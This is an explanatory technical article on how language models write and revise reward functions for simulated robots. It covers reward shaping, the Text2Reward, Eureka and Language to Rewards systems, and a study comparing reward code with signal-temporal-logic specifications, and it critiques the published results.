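# Using Language Models to Write Reward Functions for Novel Reinforcement Learning Behaviours

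## Reward functions and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains software, often a robot's controller, by trial and error. The software acts, a rule called the reward function scores what happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the software to increase its total score. Engineers have usually written reward functions by hand, which is slow. In recent systems, a language model instead writes the reward function as a short program, based on a sentence describing the wanted behaviour. Two early examples are *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The same difficulties arise whether a person or a language model writes the function, and an example with one small robot is enough to explain most of them.

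### The Hopper

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, so it can go forward, backward, up and down but not sideways. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, part of the documentation for a widely used library of training environments, lists four body parts (torso, thigh, leg and foot). Three hinges connect them. The usual task is to hop forward.

The controller is the *agent*. The *state* is where the robot's parts are and how fast they are moving at a given moment. At each step the agent observes 11 numbers, which describe the whole state except the robot's position along the track. It responds with an *action*, here three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque on each hinge. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training means changing the network's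 weights.

A *rollout* is one recorded run of a trained policy in the simulator. For the Hopper, it lasts at most 1,000 steps, about eight seconds of simulated time, and in the standard set-up it ends early if the robot falls. Two rollouts of the same policy can differ because the simulator adds a little random noise to the starting pose. The Farama Foundation notes this for the Hopper's whole family of environments.

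Training also involves chance. The network starts from random weights, and the agent tries random variations on its actions. The *training seed* is the number that fixes these random choices in a training run, and a different seed can produce a different policy from the same reward function. Researchers therefore repeat the training with different seeds. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds for most of their comparisons.

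What training tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With the common choice of 0.99, a reward 400 steps away is multiplied by about 0.018.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Suppose the Hopper should cross a line five metres ahead. The most direct reward function gives 1 when it crosses and 0 at every other step. This *sparse* reward specifies the task exactly but is very hard to learn from. An untrained policy applies more or less random torques to the hinges, so the robot topples and the reward is 0. Thousands of attempts may all score 0, which leaves the training algorithm no way to distinguish a promising failure from a hopeless one.

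A *dense* reward, such as the Hopper's standard one, also scores partial progress at every step. The Hopper's reward adds forward speed and a bonus for staying upright, then subtracts a small penalty for effort. MushroomRL's source code for the Hopper, one of several public versions, sets default weights of 1 for speed, 1 for staying upright and 0.001 for effort. The reward for a step at 1.5 metres per second with torques of 0.5, −0.5 and 1 is therefore 1.5 + 1 − 0.001 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 1), or 2.4985. The effort penalty is so small that the following comparison of three invented rollouts leaves it out.

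| Rollout | Sparse reward, plain sum | Dense reward, plain sum | Dense reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops at 1.5 m/s for 1,000 steps | 1 | 2,500 | 250 |
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Lunges at 2 m/s, falls after 100 steps | 0 | 300 | 190 |

The dense reward gives the two failures different scores, so the training algorithm has a signal to improve on. In the undiscounted sum, standing still is worth more than three times as much as lunging. With discounting, the lunge scores higher because it collects its reward early. Neither robot crosses the line, and the bonus for staying upright and the discount factor together determine which failure ranks higher, though nobody who added the bonus meant to decide that.

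### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards so that a task becomes easier to learn. The risk is that the additions change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a value to each state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

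F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reason it works is that the extra rewards cancel when they are added up. Over three steps, with discounting, their sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of all the intermediate states cancel. Over a long run, the factor multiplying the last potential shrinks towards zero. If a run can end early, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

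For the Hopper, Φ could be its forward distance from the start, in metres. Ignoring the discount, hopping from the two-metre mark to the three-metre mark adds 1 to the reward, and sliding back subtracts 1. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the intuition that shaping rewards should sum to zero around any closed loop. If a designer instead gave a reward of 1 for each metre gained and no penalty for metres lost, the robot could rock back and forth between the two marks and collect reward for as long as the run lasts.

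Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of addition to the reward may make a worse policy optimal. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is optimal.) Their guarantee applies to the optimal policy, but a training run of limited length may never find it, and a poor potential can still slow learning.

Reward code written by language models usually does not have this form. Wang and colleagues note that their own generated rewards ignore the discount correction and may include terms such as a penalty for standing around. They point out that a bonus given only once, such as one for picking up a key, cannot accumulate but can still change which route is preferable, and that a bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing. Many hand-written rewards also lack this form. For example,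 the Hopper's built-in bonus for staying upright adds reward at every step that is never subtracted later.

### The reward that trains and the measure that judges

If the reward function may contain hints and bonuses, a high return no longer proves that the robot did the task. Researchers therefore use a separate measure, called the *fitness function*, to check whether the trained policy does what the designer wanted.

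Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), gave the distinction a formal shape. They consider an agent, a set of reward functions it could learn from, a range of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's entire history. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest fitness on average. Ma and colleagues adapted this into a *reward design problem* with four parts:

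- a world model M, which says what states and actions exist and how one state leads to the next;
- a space ℛ of possible reward functions;
- a learning algorithm 𝒜, which takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy;
- a fitness function F, which gives any policy a single score.

The problem is to find the R in ℛ that maximises F(𝒜(R)). The designer can submit a policy to F and get its score, but does not need to know how F computes it. For the Hopper, M is the simulator and F could be the sparse test of whether the robot crosses the line. When a language model is the designer, ℛ is the set of programs it could write using the simulator's variables.

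Training an agent directly on F can leave it with lower fitness than training it on a different reward, as an experiment by Singh and colleagues shows. Their agent lived in a six-by-six grid with two boxes and gained one unit of fitness each time it ate. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best one took away 0.05 units of reward per step when the agent was hungry, but only 0.01 if it had just opened a box. This difference made the agent practise opening boxes while they were still empty, so it was ready when the food arrived. It ate more over its lifetime than an agent trained on the best reward that tracked eating alone. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis state the general principle that when an agent is limited in what it can achieve, its designer can gain by giving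 it goals that differ from the designer's own.

The formula includes the learning algorithm, so the best reward function depends on the algorithm, and one that is good for one learner may not be good for another.

Benchmarks usually come with a test of success and a hand-written dense reward. Researchers compare generated reward code against this hand-written reward, which is called the *expert reward*, or the "oracle" in Xie and colleagues' terms. Some behaviours have neither an expert reward nor a test of success. For example, Xie and colleagues judged the Hopper's back flip by watching video.

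### How practitioners do it

Singh and colleagues could search by brute force because their grid was tiny. People working on larger problems guess at a reward function, train an agent with it, look at the result and adjust. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had used trial and error on their most recent one. Eighteen had evaluated their attempts by watching the agent after training. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had rewritten the reward to close it.

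Ma and colleagues also cite the survey as finding that 89% of practitioners considered their own rewards sub-optimal. The published paper does not contain that number, so it is better not to use it. The closest survey question was whether respondents saw sub-optimal behaviour after training. Four of the 24 said no, so at most 20, or 83%, could have said yes. That question is also about the agent's behaviour, which can be poor for reasons other than the reward. The 92% figure is sound, though the sample is small.

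In an experiment in the same paper, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible fed, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 16 of the 30 people (53%) submitted numbers that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the failures would have been easy to miss, because 25 of the 30 reward functions were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, and many failed only when the two were far apart.

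The usual mistake was to rank the four situations from best to worst and give each a matching number. One participant gave 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. The ranking is defensible, but using these numbers as rewards encourages the agent to stand at the water and drink forever, because it gets 0.3 for every step there and risks −1 by walking to the food. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, and only 30% of the participants said anything that showed they were considering this.

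Booth and colleagues also tested whether reward functions that work well for one learner work well for another. They trained agents in the same grid with 5,196 reward functions, using discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and compared how the functions ranked under each. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward function produced about 13,000 fed steps over all of training at 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. When four algorithms were compared on 107 reward functions that the participants had written, the best agreement between any two algorithms was 0.25. These results all come from one toy world, and the size of the effect could be quite different on a robot.

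### Simulators and training algorithms

Nearly all studies of language models as reward writers use a handful of simulated worlds. MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose standard robots include the Hopper and the Ant. The Ant is a four-legged robot with eight hinges that moves in three dimensions, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page. ManiSkill2 is a collection of tasks in which a robot handles objects under realistic physics, such as picking up a cube or opening a cabinet door. MetaWorld is a benchmark of many tasks for one simulated arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a handle. Isaac Gym runs many copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor, and Ma and colleagues report that it speeds up training by up to a thousand times. MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only nearby cells and must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

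Two training algorithms recur. PPO (proximal policy optimization) collects fresh experience with the current policy and limits how much each update can change it. SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for varied actions. For each task, Xie and colleagues chose whichever algorithm worked better with the expert reward, then kept the same settings for the generated code. Ma and colleagues used PPO with settings that suited the human-written rewards. These choices probably favour the expert reward in the comparison, because reward functions transferred poorly between learners in Booth and colleagues' grid.

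## How a sentence becomes reward code

A language model given only the words "open the cabinet door" can write a plausible reward function, but the simulator will probably fail to run it. Those words don't specify the door's name in the simulator, whether the hinge is measured in degrees or radians, or which direction counts as open. Systems that generate reward code therefore send the model a description of the simulated world along with the sentence. They differ in what else they send and in how much of the reward the model writes.

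### From instruction to running code

Xie and colleagues begin with an instruction, usually a sentence or two long. For one ManiSkill2 task, the instruction is "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters." Others are more technical. The cabinet door instruction adds that the task is over when the door's `qpos` (the simulator's name for a joint's position) exceeds its target `qpos`, so the person writing it has already told the model which variable measures success.

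The prompt then describes the environment as a set of Python classes. A class lists the properties and functions of one kind of object. In the ManiSkill2 prompt, the environment has two cubes and a robot. The robot has a gripper position, seven joint positions and velocities, a number for how far the gripper is open, and a function that returns whether the gripper is holding a given object. Entries have a type, such as an array of three numbers, and usually a short comment. One line sets the cube's half-width to 0.02, and its comment gives the unit, metres. Someone who knows the simulator writes these classes once, and they can be reused for other tasks in the same environment.

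Advice and helper functions come next. For manipulation tasks, the advice lists the usual parts of a reward: the distance from the gripper to the object, the distance from the object to its goal, a penalty for large actions, and optional constraints. It also includes a recommendation to write the reward in stages with nested if-else statements. The helper functions handle calculations that are easy to get wrong, such as combining rotations or finding the shortest distance between two sets of points.

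All this makes up the zero-shot prompt. The few-shot prompt adds one worked example from a library that pairs instructions with verified reward functions. A separate model turns each instruction into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar sentences, and the program retrieves the library entry whose embedding is closest to that of the new instruction. Before searching, the program removes the expert reward for the current task from the library so that the language model cannot copy it.

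GPT-4 then writes an explanation of what the task means and a function that takes the robot's action and returns one number. Xie and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one, to 0.7, so the same prompt gives different functions on different runs.

In the last step, a Python interpreter runs the function. If the function crashes, the model gets the error message and writes a corrected version, and this repeats until the code runs. Xie and colleagues report that this cuts the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero.

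### What the errors look like

To see what the loop has to fix, Xie and colleagues turned it off and read 100 functions from each setting, ten for each of ten ManiSkill2 tasks.

| Outcome | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without error | 87% | 90% |
| Uses an attribute that belongs to another class | 6% | 4% |
| Uses an attribute that does not exist | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong syntax, or arrays of mismatched shape | 3% | 3% |
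| Imports a function from the wrong package | 1% | 1% |

Most of the errors involve wrong names. The model wrote valid Python but tried to use an attribute on a cube that only a robot has, or invented an attribute. With 100 functions per setting, the three-point gap between zero-shot and few-shot could easily be due to chance. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes.

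A reward function can run without error and still reward the wrong behaviour. The zero-shot function for the cabinet door runs, but it adds 1 to the reward at every step in which the handle is at rest, whether the door is open or shut. A robot that never touches the door therefore collects this bonus from the start. The robot learned to open the door anyway. When such a term does ruin the behaviour, the fault shows up only after training, which took between half an hour and ten hours per ManiSkill2 policy.

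### How much of the reward the model writes

Text2Reward lets the model write any function it likes. Earlier in 2023, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had allowed much less. Their system splits the work between two prompts. The first asks the model to describe the motion by filling in a template, with blanks for things like the height of the torso, its tilt and the position of each foot. The second asks it to turn the description into calls to preset functions, each of which sets the target for one or more reward terms. Programmers wrote the terms in advance, and the total always has the same form:

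R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here ψᵢ is a target the model chooses, rᵢ is the gap between the robot's current state and that target, nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty (in the experiments, by squaring it), and wᵢ is a weight. The model can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero.

Their main example is a request for a four-legged robot to stand up on two feet. The description gives a torso tilt of 90 degrees and a torso height of 0.7 metres, with both front feet 0.7 metres off the ground. On all fours, the torso is level and about 0.3 metres high. The height gap is 0.4 metres, which squares to 0.16 and is multiplied by a weight of 1. The tilt gap is 1.57 radians, which squares to 2.47 and is multiplied by a weight of 0.6. These two terms contribute −0.16 − 1.48 = −1.64 to the reward, and they rise to 0 as the robot reaches the pose.

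The written description helps the model write a more complete reward. When asked to turn on a faucet without the description, the model set only one target, that the faucet should be open. With the description, it also added a term that rewards bringing the hand to the handle. Without that term, a robot whose hand starts elsewhere gets no reward for moving toward the handle.

Yu and colleagues use a planner instead of training a policy. At every control step, it searches for a short sequence of actions with a high reward, applies the first one and plans again, so a user sees the result immediately. They tested 17 tasks on a simulated quadruped and a simulated robot hand, with ten model responses per task and 50 trials per response. They report that their system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model called ready-made skills. In ten attempts at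 each task, a real robot arm picked up an apple seven times, picked up a cube seven times and opened a drawer eight times.

The preset terms help the model avoid errors but limit the behaviours it can specify. Each type of robot needs its own template, and the reward cannot change as the task proceeds. When Xie and colleagues adapted the method to ManiSkill2, it applied to only two tasks, because its terms treat an object as a single point. An office chair needs many points because the gripper can push on almost any part of it, so Text2Reward's code measures the distance from the gripper to the nearest part of the chair's surface.

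Eureka drops both the template and the hand-written classes. Ma and colleagues give the model source code from the simulated environment. A script cuts this code down to the part that computes the robot's observations, which saves money and lets the code fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The prompt leaves out any existing reward code. It also contains the task description and tips that apply to any task. For example, the function must use only variables that the environment provides and return each part of the reward separately as well as the total.

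Python classes may therefore be more a convenience than a necessity. In one test, Ma and colleagues used a version of the Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, whose observation is a single array of 376 numbers explained in a comment. The robot reached a forward speed of 7.68 with the generated reward and 5.92 with the official one.

However, source code already reflects a person's decisions about which quantities matter. The observation code for another version of the Humanoid computes how upright the torso is, which way it faces and how far away the target is. It also stores the current and previous values of "potentials", which is based on the distance to the target. The difference between the two values gives the robot's speed towards the target, which is close to what the task's fitness function measures. The model still has to choose and combine these quantities.

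The sentence can also describe the task wrongly. Ma and colleagues took their descriptions from the benchmarks where they could, and the one for DoorOpenInward asks for an open door to be closed. The fitness function apparently requires the opposite, since it counts a success when the door handles are far apart. Eureka can recover from a bad description because it samples many reward functions and keeps those with the best fitness. A system that writes only one reward function would depend on the description being correct.

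*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) groups all three systems under rewards written by language models, but people have to prepare different things for each.

| System | What people prepare | What the model writes | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | Motion template and preset reward terms for each type of robot | A description, then targets for the terms | No new terms, no stages |
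| Text2Reward | Python classes, helper functions, and examples in the few-shot version | A complete function | Only what the classes expose |
| Eureka | Existing environment code and a fitness function | A complete function, with its parts listed | Only what the observation code exposes |

Ma and colleagues compared free-form code with preset terms on 29 tasks. The preset terms did about as well on simple problems such as balancing a pole, but fell far behind on robots with many joints, even against the free-form code from Eureka's first round of attempts. For the Humanoid, the model set targets for torso height, speed and direction, and the resulting reward scored 0 on a scale where 0 is training on the fitness function alone and 1 is the expert reward. Ma and colleagues had to design the templates and terms themselves, and a different design could have scored differently, a weakness they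 partly acknowledge. They borrowed pieces of the expert rewards to help the preset terms, but gave every term equal weight and trained policies, whereas Yu and colleagues had used a planner.

### Why stages matter

Free-form code can also reward different behaviour at different stages of a task. The expert reward for the cabinet door, which Xie and colleagues reprint, shows why this can help. Once the gripper is at the handle, the function adds up to 1.5 for opening speed until the door reaches its target angle. The speed bonus then stops, and the function adds a fixed 3.5, subtracts a penalty for any movement of the door, and adds 1 if the door is nearly still. The fixed 3.5 includes 1.5 to make up for the lost speed bonus, so the robot does not lose reward by finishing.

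Without the conditions, the bonus and the penalty for moving the door would apply at the same time. The expert reward for Push Chair has a similar conflict, because it favours speed towards the target until the chair is within 15 centimetres, then stillness. Lifting a cube involves less conflict. Being near the cube, gripping it and raising it are good throughout, so a plain sum can work.

Xie and colleagues tested this by removing every if-else statement from the expert rewards for six ManiSkill2 tasks and summing the remaining terms. On Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Turn Faucet, the stripped rewards did about as well as Text2Reward's zero-shot code. They failed on the three harder tasks (cabinet door, cabinet drawer and Push Chair).

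That is good evidence that these expert rewards need their conditions, but weaker evidence that the tasks require conditional rewards, because an expert who intended to write a plain sum would have chosen different terms and weights. Text2Reward's zero-shot function for the cabinet door is nearly a plain sum, with one condition for the bonus at rest, and it worked. The few-shot function left out the final stage of steadying the door, and Xie and colleagues say this is why the robot learned faster with it than with the expert reward. Push Chair is stronger evidence for stages, because the zero-shot function, which adds up its terms throughout, could not solve the task reliably, whereas the staged few-shot function could.

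### Results on manipulation tasks

Xie and colleagues trained policies on 17 manipulation tasks, ten from MetaWorld and seven from ManiSkill2. On 13 of them, the generated code was comparable to or better than the expert reward in success rate and speed of learning. On four, it was better on at least one of those measures. They judged this from learning curves averaged over five training seeds, and stated no margin for "comparable". GPT-4 beat two open models of the time, Llama 2 and Code Llama, on most MetaWorld tasks. Xie and colleagues also moved policies for picking up and stacking cubes to a real robot arm and showed them working in videos, but didn't give a success rate.

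Some of the ManiSkill2 results depend on the retrieved examples, which were expert reward functions for other tasks. Zero-shot code, written without them, beat few-shot code on the faucet and cabinet door tasks, and Xie and colleagues blame the quality and relevance of the examples.

The printed functions also show how closely the model followed its example. The expert reward for Lift Cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, while the one for Pick Cube gives 5 and 1. The few-shot code swaps these weights, giving 2.25 and 0.25 for Pick Cube and 5 and 1 for Lift Cube. The most likely explanation is that the expert reward retrieved for each task was the other task's, and the model copied the weights. Xie and colleagues take the changed weights in Pick Cube, where the few-shot code beat the expert's, as a sign that language models can tune such numbers, but copying explains the change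 better. The copied weights did work, but this pair of tasks is poor evidence that the model can choose such weights well.

### A worked example: the Ant waves a leg

A benchmark task such as lifting a cube has an expert reward to imitate. For leg waving there was none, so the zero-shot function that Xie and colleagues print for the Ant is a purer case of a model turning a sentence into a measure. The instruction was "Control the Ant to stay in place while waving its right front leg." The Ant has two joints in each leg, which the code calls the leg joint and the ankle joint. Written as a formula, the function is

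R = 0.2(|l₁| + |a₁|) − 0.1 Σ(|lᵢ| + |aᵢ|) − |z − 0.75| − 0.1(|vₓ| + |v_y|) − 0.1(|ωₓ| + |ω_y| + |ω_z|)

Here l₁ and a₁ are the speeds of the leg and ankle joints in the right front leg, in radians per second. The sum runs over the other three legs. The torso's height in metres is z, its horizontal velocities are vₓ and v_y, and its rates of rotation are ωₓ, ω_y and ω_z.

If the torso stays still at a height of 0.75 metres and each moving joint turns at 5 radians per second, the reward per step is as follows.

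| Behaviour | Right front leg | Other legs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waves the right front leg | 0.2 × (5 + 5) = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shakes all four legs | 0.2 × (5 + 5) = 2 | −0.1 × 3 × (5 + 5) = −3 | −1 |

The ranking is right. Without the penalties on the other legs, an Ant that shook all over would score as well as one that waved. The penalties are fairly mild, so an Ant that shakes one extra leg still gets 1 per step, which is better than standing still.

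The function is weakest at capturing "waving", because it measures only how fast the joints move, and a joint can move fast without travelling far. A joint that swings through half a radian (about 29 degrees) and back in one second covers 1 radian in total. So does a joint that trembles ten times through a twentieth of a radian (about 3 degrees) and back in the same time. Both average 1 radian per second, so both add an average of 0.2 per step, but the first motion would look like a slow wave and the second like a shiver. Large and small motions with the same average speed also add equal amounts at higher speeds, as long as the motors can keep up.

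The function also has no term for lifting the foot off the ground. A comment in the code mentions keeping the Ant in place, but the terms for horizontal movement penalise only velocity, not position. Drifting sideways at 0.2 metres per second reduces the reward by 0.02 per step, a hundredth of the reward for waving the leg, and moves the Ant a metre in five seconds.

Training evidently produced acceptable behaviour, because Xie and colleagues judged 95% of the video rollouts successful, but the reward function did not guarantee this. A reward for the height of the foot at different moments would come closer to the meaning of the word. Language to Rewards is more restricted, but it can specify this request more exactly because it has a preset term of this kind, in which the model sets how far and how often a foot should move up and down.

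### Rewards from logical specifications

In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (September 2026) added a step between the sentence and the reward. They asked language models for logical specifications of good behaviour, calculated the reward from those, and compared the result with reward code that a language model wrote directly.

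The specifications use *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, for example that the torso has stayed above a minimum height throughout the last few steps. Each statement has a score called its *robustness*, which is the margin by which it holds at the worst moment. Suppose the minimum is 0.20 metres and the torso's heights over three steps are 0.26, 0.21 and 0.24. The margins are 0.06, 0.01 and 0.04, so the robustness is 0.01. If the torso dips to 0.18, the robustness becomes −0.02. Because the score changes gradually as the robot gets closer to or further from satisfying the statement, it can serve as a dense reward.

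GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 each wrote a set of statements with the thresholds left blank. Atasever and colleagues filled in the thresholds using 50 recordings of expert controllers for each of three speed ranges. They discarded any statement with a negative median robustness on the recordings, because the experts violated it at more than half of the points checked. They grouped the remaining scores under safety, speed tracking and gait, squeezed each group into the range from −1 to 1, and took a weighted sum of the groups.

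The robot was a simulated version of Google's Barkour, a quadruped with 12 joints, and its task was to move forward at a commanded speed. In one setting, the robot could use any gait. In the other, the prompt prescribed a walking trot up to 0.7 metres per second, a trot up to 1.7, and at higher speeds a bound, in which the front legs land together and then the hind legs. Atasever and colleagues trained every policy with PPO and tested it at nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second, with 20 rollouts at each. A rollout succeeded if the average speed was within 15% of the command. One baseline was direct reward code, which they generated by running Text2Reward with GPT-5.5. The others were a standard hand-made reward, human-written specifications from earlier work, and a set of expert controllers switched according to speed.

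The table shows the number of speeds, out of nine, at which each approach succeeded. A dash means the study gives no result for that setting.

| Source of the reward | Any gait: held the speed | Prescribed gait: held the speed | Prescribed gait: used the right gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward code, GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Specifications by GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Specifications by Qwen 3.6 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
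| Specifications by people | – | 9 | 9 |
| Standard hand-made reward | 7 | – | – |
| Expert controllers | – | 6 | 6 |

The abstract highlights the results with prescribed gaits, where the policy from Qwen's specifications stayed upright and held its speed in every rollout, while the Text2Reward policy scored 0% on both measures at 1.9 metres per second and above. These figures are correct but one-sided. When the robot could choose its own gait, Text2Reward succeeded at every speed, while Qwen's specifications led to falls from 1.6 metres per second upward. Text2Reward also used the least energy per unit of weight and distance of the free-gait policies at the six lowest speeds.

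Comparing Qwen's specifications with GPT-5.5's code also changes both the model and the method. When GPT-5.5 wrote both the specifications and the code, the two methods tied on speed in each setting. With prescribed gaits, both failed at the three highest speeds. The specification policy stayed upright there but missed the commanded speed, while the Text2Reward policy fell every time. The specification policy also used the right gait at five speeds, compared with three for the Text2Reward policy. So with the same model, specifications did somewhat better when the gait was prescribed. Specifications written by people did better than those written by either model.

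The specifications also had help that the direct code did not. Their thresholds came from 150 expert recordings, whereas Text2Reward had to choose its own numbers. Atasever and colleagues also tried five lengths for the window over which they calculate robustness and picked the best for each model, but they describe no similar tuning for Text2Reward. With prescribed gaits, Qwen's specifications succeeded in 100% of rollouts with the shortest window and 28% with the longest. Atasever and colleagues suggest that a long window lets an old mistake affect the reward for many steps, which makes it harder to identify during training which action was at fault. If so, temporal logic's ability to look far back contributed little to Qwen's best result. GPT-5.5's specifications for prescribed gaits did slightly better with long windows, at 67% against 56%.

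The percentages are less reliable than they look, because the study averages over 20 rollouts at each speed but reports no repeats with new training seeds or new samples of reward code. A single poor reward function could therefore explain the Text2Reward failures. Commanded speeds in training went up to only 1.9 metres per second, so the tests at 2.0 and 2.1 were slightly outside the training range. All of the work was done in simulation.

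Videos of the free-gait policies showed that both the Text2Reward policy and the one from GPT-5.5's specifications had learned a bound-like gait and used it at every speed. At 0.3 metres per second, a slow walking speed, the robot moved its legs rapidly and its body bounced up and down. It still scored 100%, because the test measured only average forward speed.

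## How the code is revised after training

A language model writes its first reward function before any robot has trained on it, so it must estimate how large each term will be once the robot moves and whether the training algorithm can increase it. These estimates are often poor. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's first-round rewards did worse on average than expert-written ones and overtook them only after revision. How well a reward function works also depends on the learning algorithm, so reading the code more carefully would not solve this. The systems in this section therefore train a policy, then have the model rewrite the code based on the results.

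### Eureka's search

One round of Eureka goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from the same prompt.
2. The system trains one policy on each function that runs.
3. The fitness function scores each policy, and the system keeps the reward function behind the best one.
4. A script writes a *reward reflection*, a text summary of how each part of that reward function moved during training.
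5. GPT-4 receives the winning function and its reflection, and writes the next 16.

After five rounds, the system returns the best function from any round. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times from scratch for each task and reported the best result, so a single task could involve 400 reward functions (5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 functions per round). Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

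Text2Reward repairs code that crashes, while Eureka samples 16 functions at a time so that at least one is likely to run. If each function independently had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash would be 1 in 65,536. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one function in the first round ran.

Each round starts from the previous round's best reward function, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The prompt contains only that function and its reflection, so GPT-4 has no record of what failed two rounds ago and may try it again. The system also judges each candidate on a single training run, so a function can score highest in its round because of a lucky random seed.

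### One reflection and the edit that followed

In one of the examples that Ma and colleagues print, the task is to make the Humanoid run as fast as possible. The fitness function measures its speed towards a target. In the second round, the winning reward function was

R = e^v + e^h

where v is forward speed in metres per second and h is the height of the torso in metres. The reflection listed each term at ten checkpoints, along with the fitness and the average length of an episode. Three of the ten are enough to show the pattern.

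| Quantity | First checkpoint | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Fitness | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Episode length (steps) | 32 | 128 | 136 |

Every reflection gives the model the same advice after the numbers. The model should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that barely changes, and if one term is much larger than the others, it should bring that term into range.

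GPT-4 pointed out that the posture term had hardly moved. It then wrote

R = e^(v/5) + e^(h/10) − e^(‖a‖/5)

where ‖a‖ is the overall size of the action, so the last term penalises effort. The best fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The new divisors greatly change the balance between the speed and posture terms. For a robot running at 5.3 metres per second with its torso at 1.18 metres, the old function added about 21 to the reward for going 0.1 metres per second faster and subtracted about 0.3 for sinking by 0.1 metres, so speed counted roughly 68 times as much. Under the new function, the two amounts are about 0.058 and 0.011, a ratio of 5. Posture now matters more relative to speed, although the posture term itself is flatter than before. The same edit added the effort penalty, so it is unclear from the higher score which change helped.

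A higher score also doesn't prove that the model's explanation was right. In another example, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. But for any speed ω above 5 radians per second, the code subtracts e^(−10(ω − 5)), which shrinks as the speed increases. The penalty is about 0.37 at 5.1 radians per second and only 0.007 at 5.5. It does almost nothing to discourage fast spinning, so the improvement must have come from something else, possibly from picking the best of 16 new attempts.

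### The benchmark

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks come with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The other 20, from the Bidexterous Manipulation benchmark, use a pair of simulated hands for tasks such as opening a bottle or throwing an object from one hand to the other. For each final reward function, they trained five policies, took each policy's highest fitness across ten checkpoints, and averaged the five numbers.

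Fitness means something different on each task, so they put the results on a common scale, the *human normalised score*:

(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness function, and "Human" is the result of training on the expert reward. Suppose an Ant reaches a speed of 1 when trained on the fitness function, 6 with the expert reward and 7 with a generated reward. The generated reward then scores (7 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1.2, which is 20% higher than the expert reward's score of 1.

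The abstract states that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because the results section reports that Eureka matched or exceeded the expert reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

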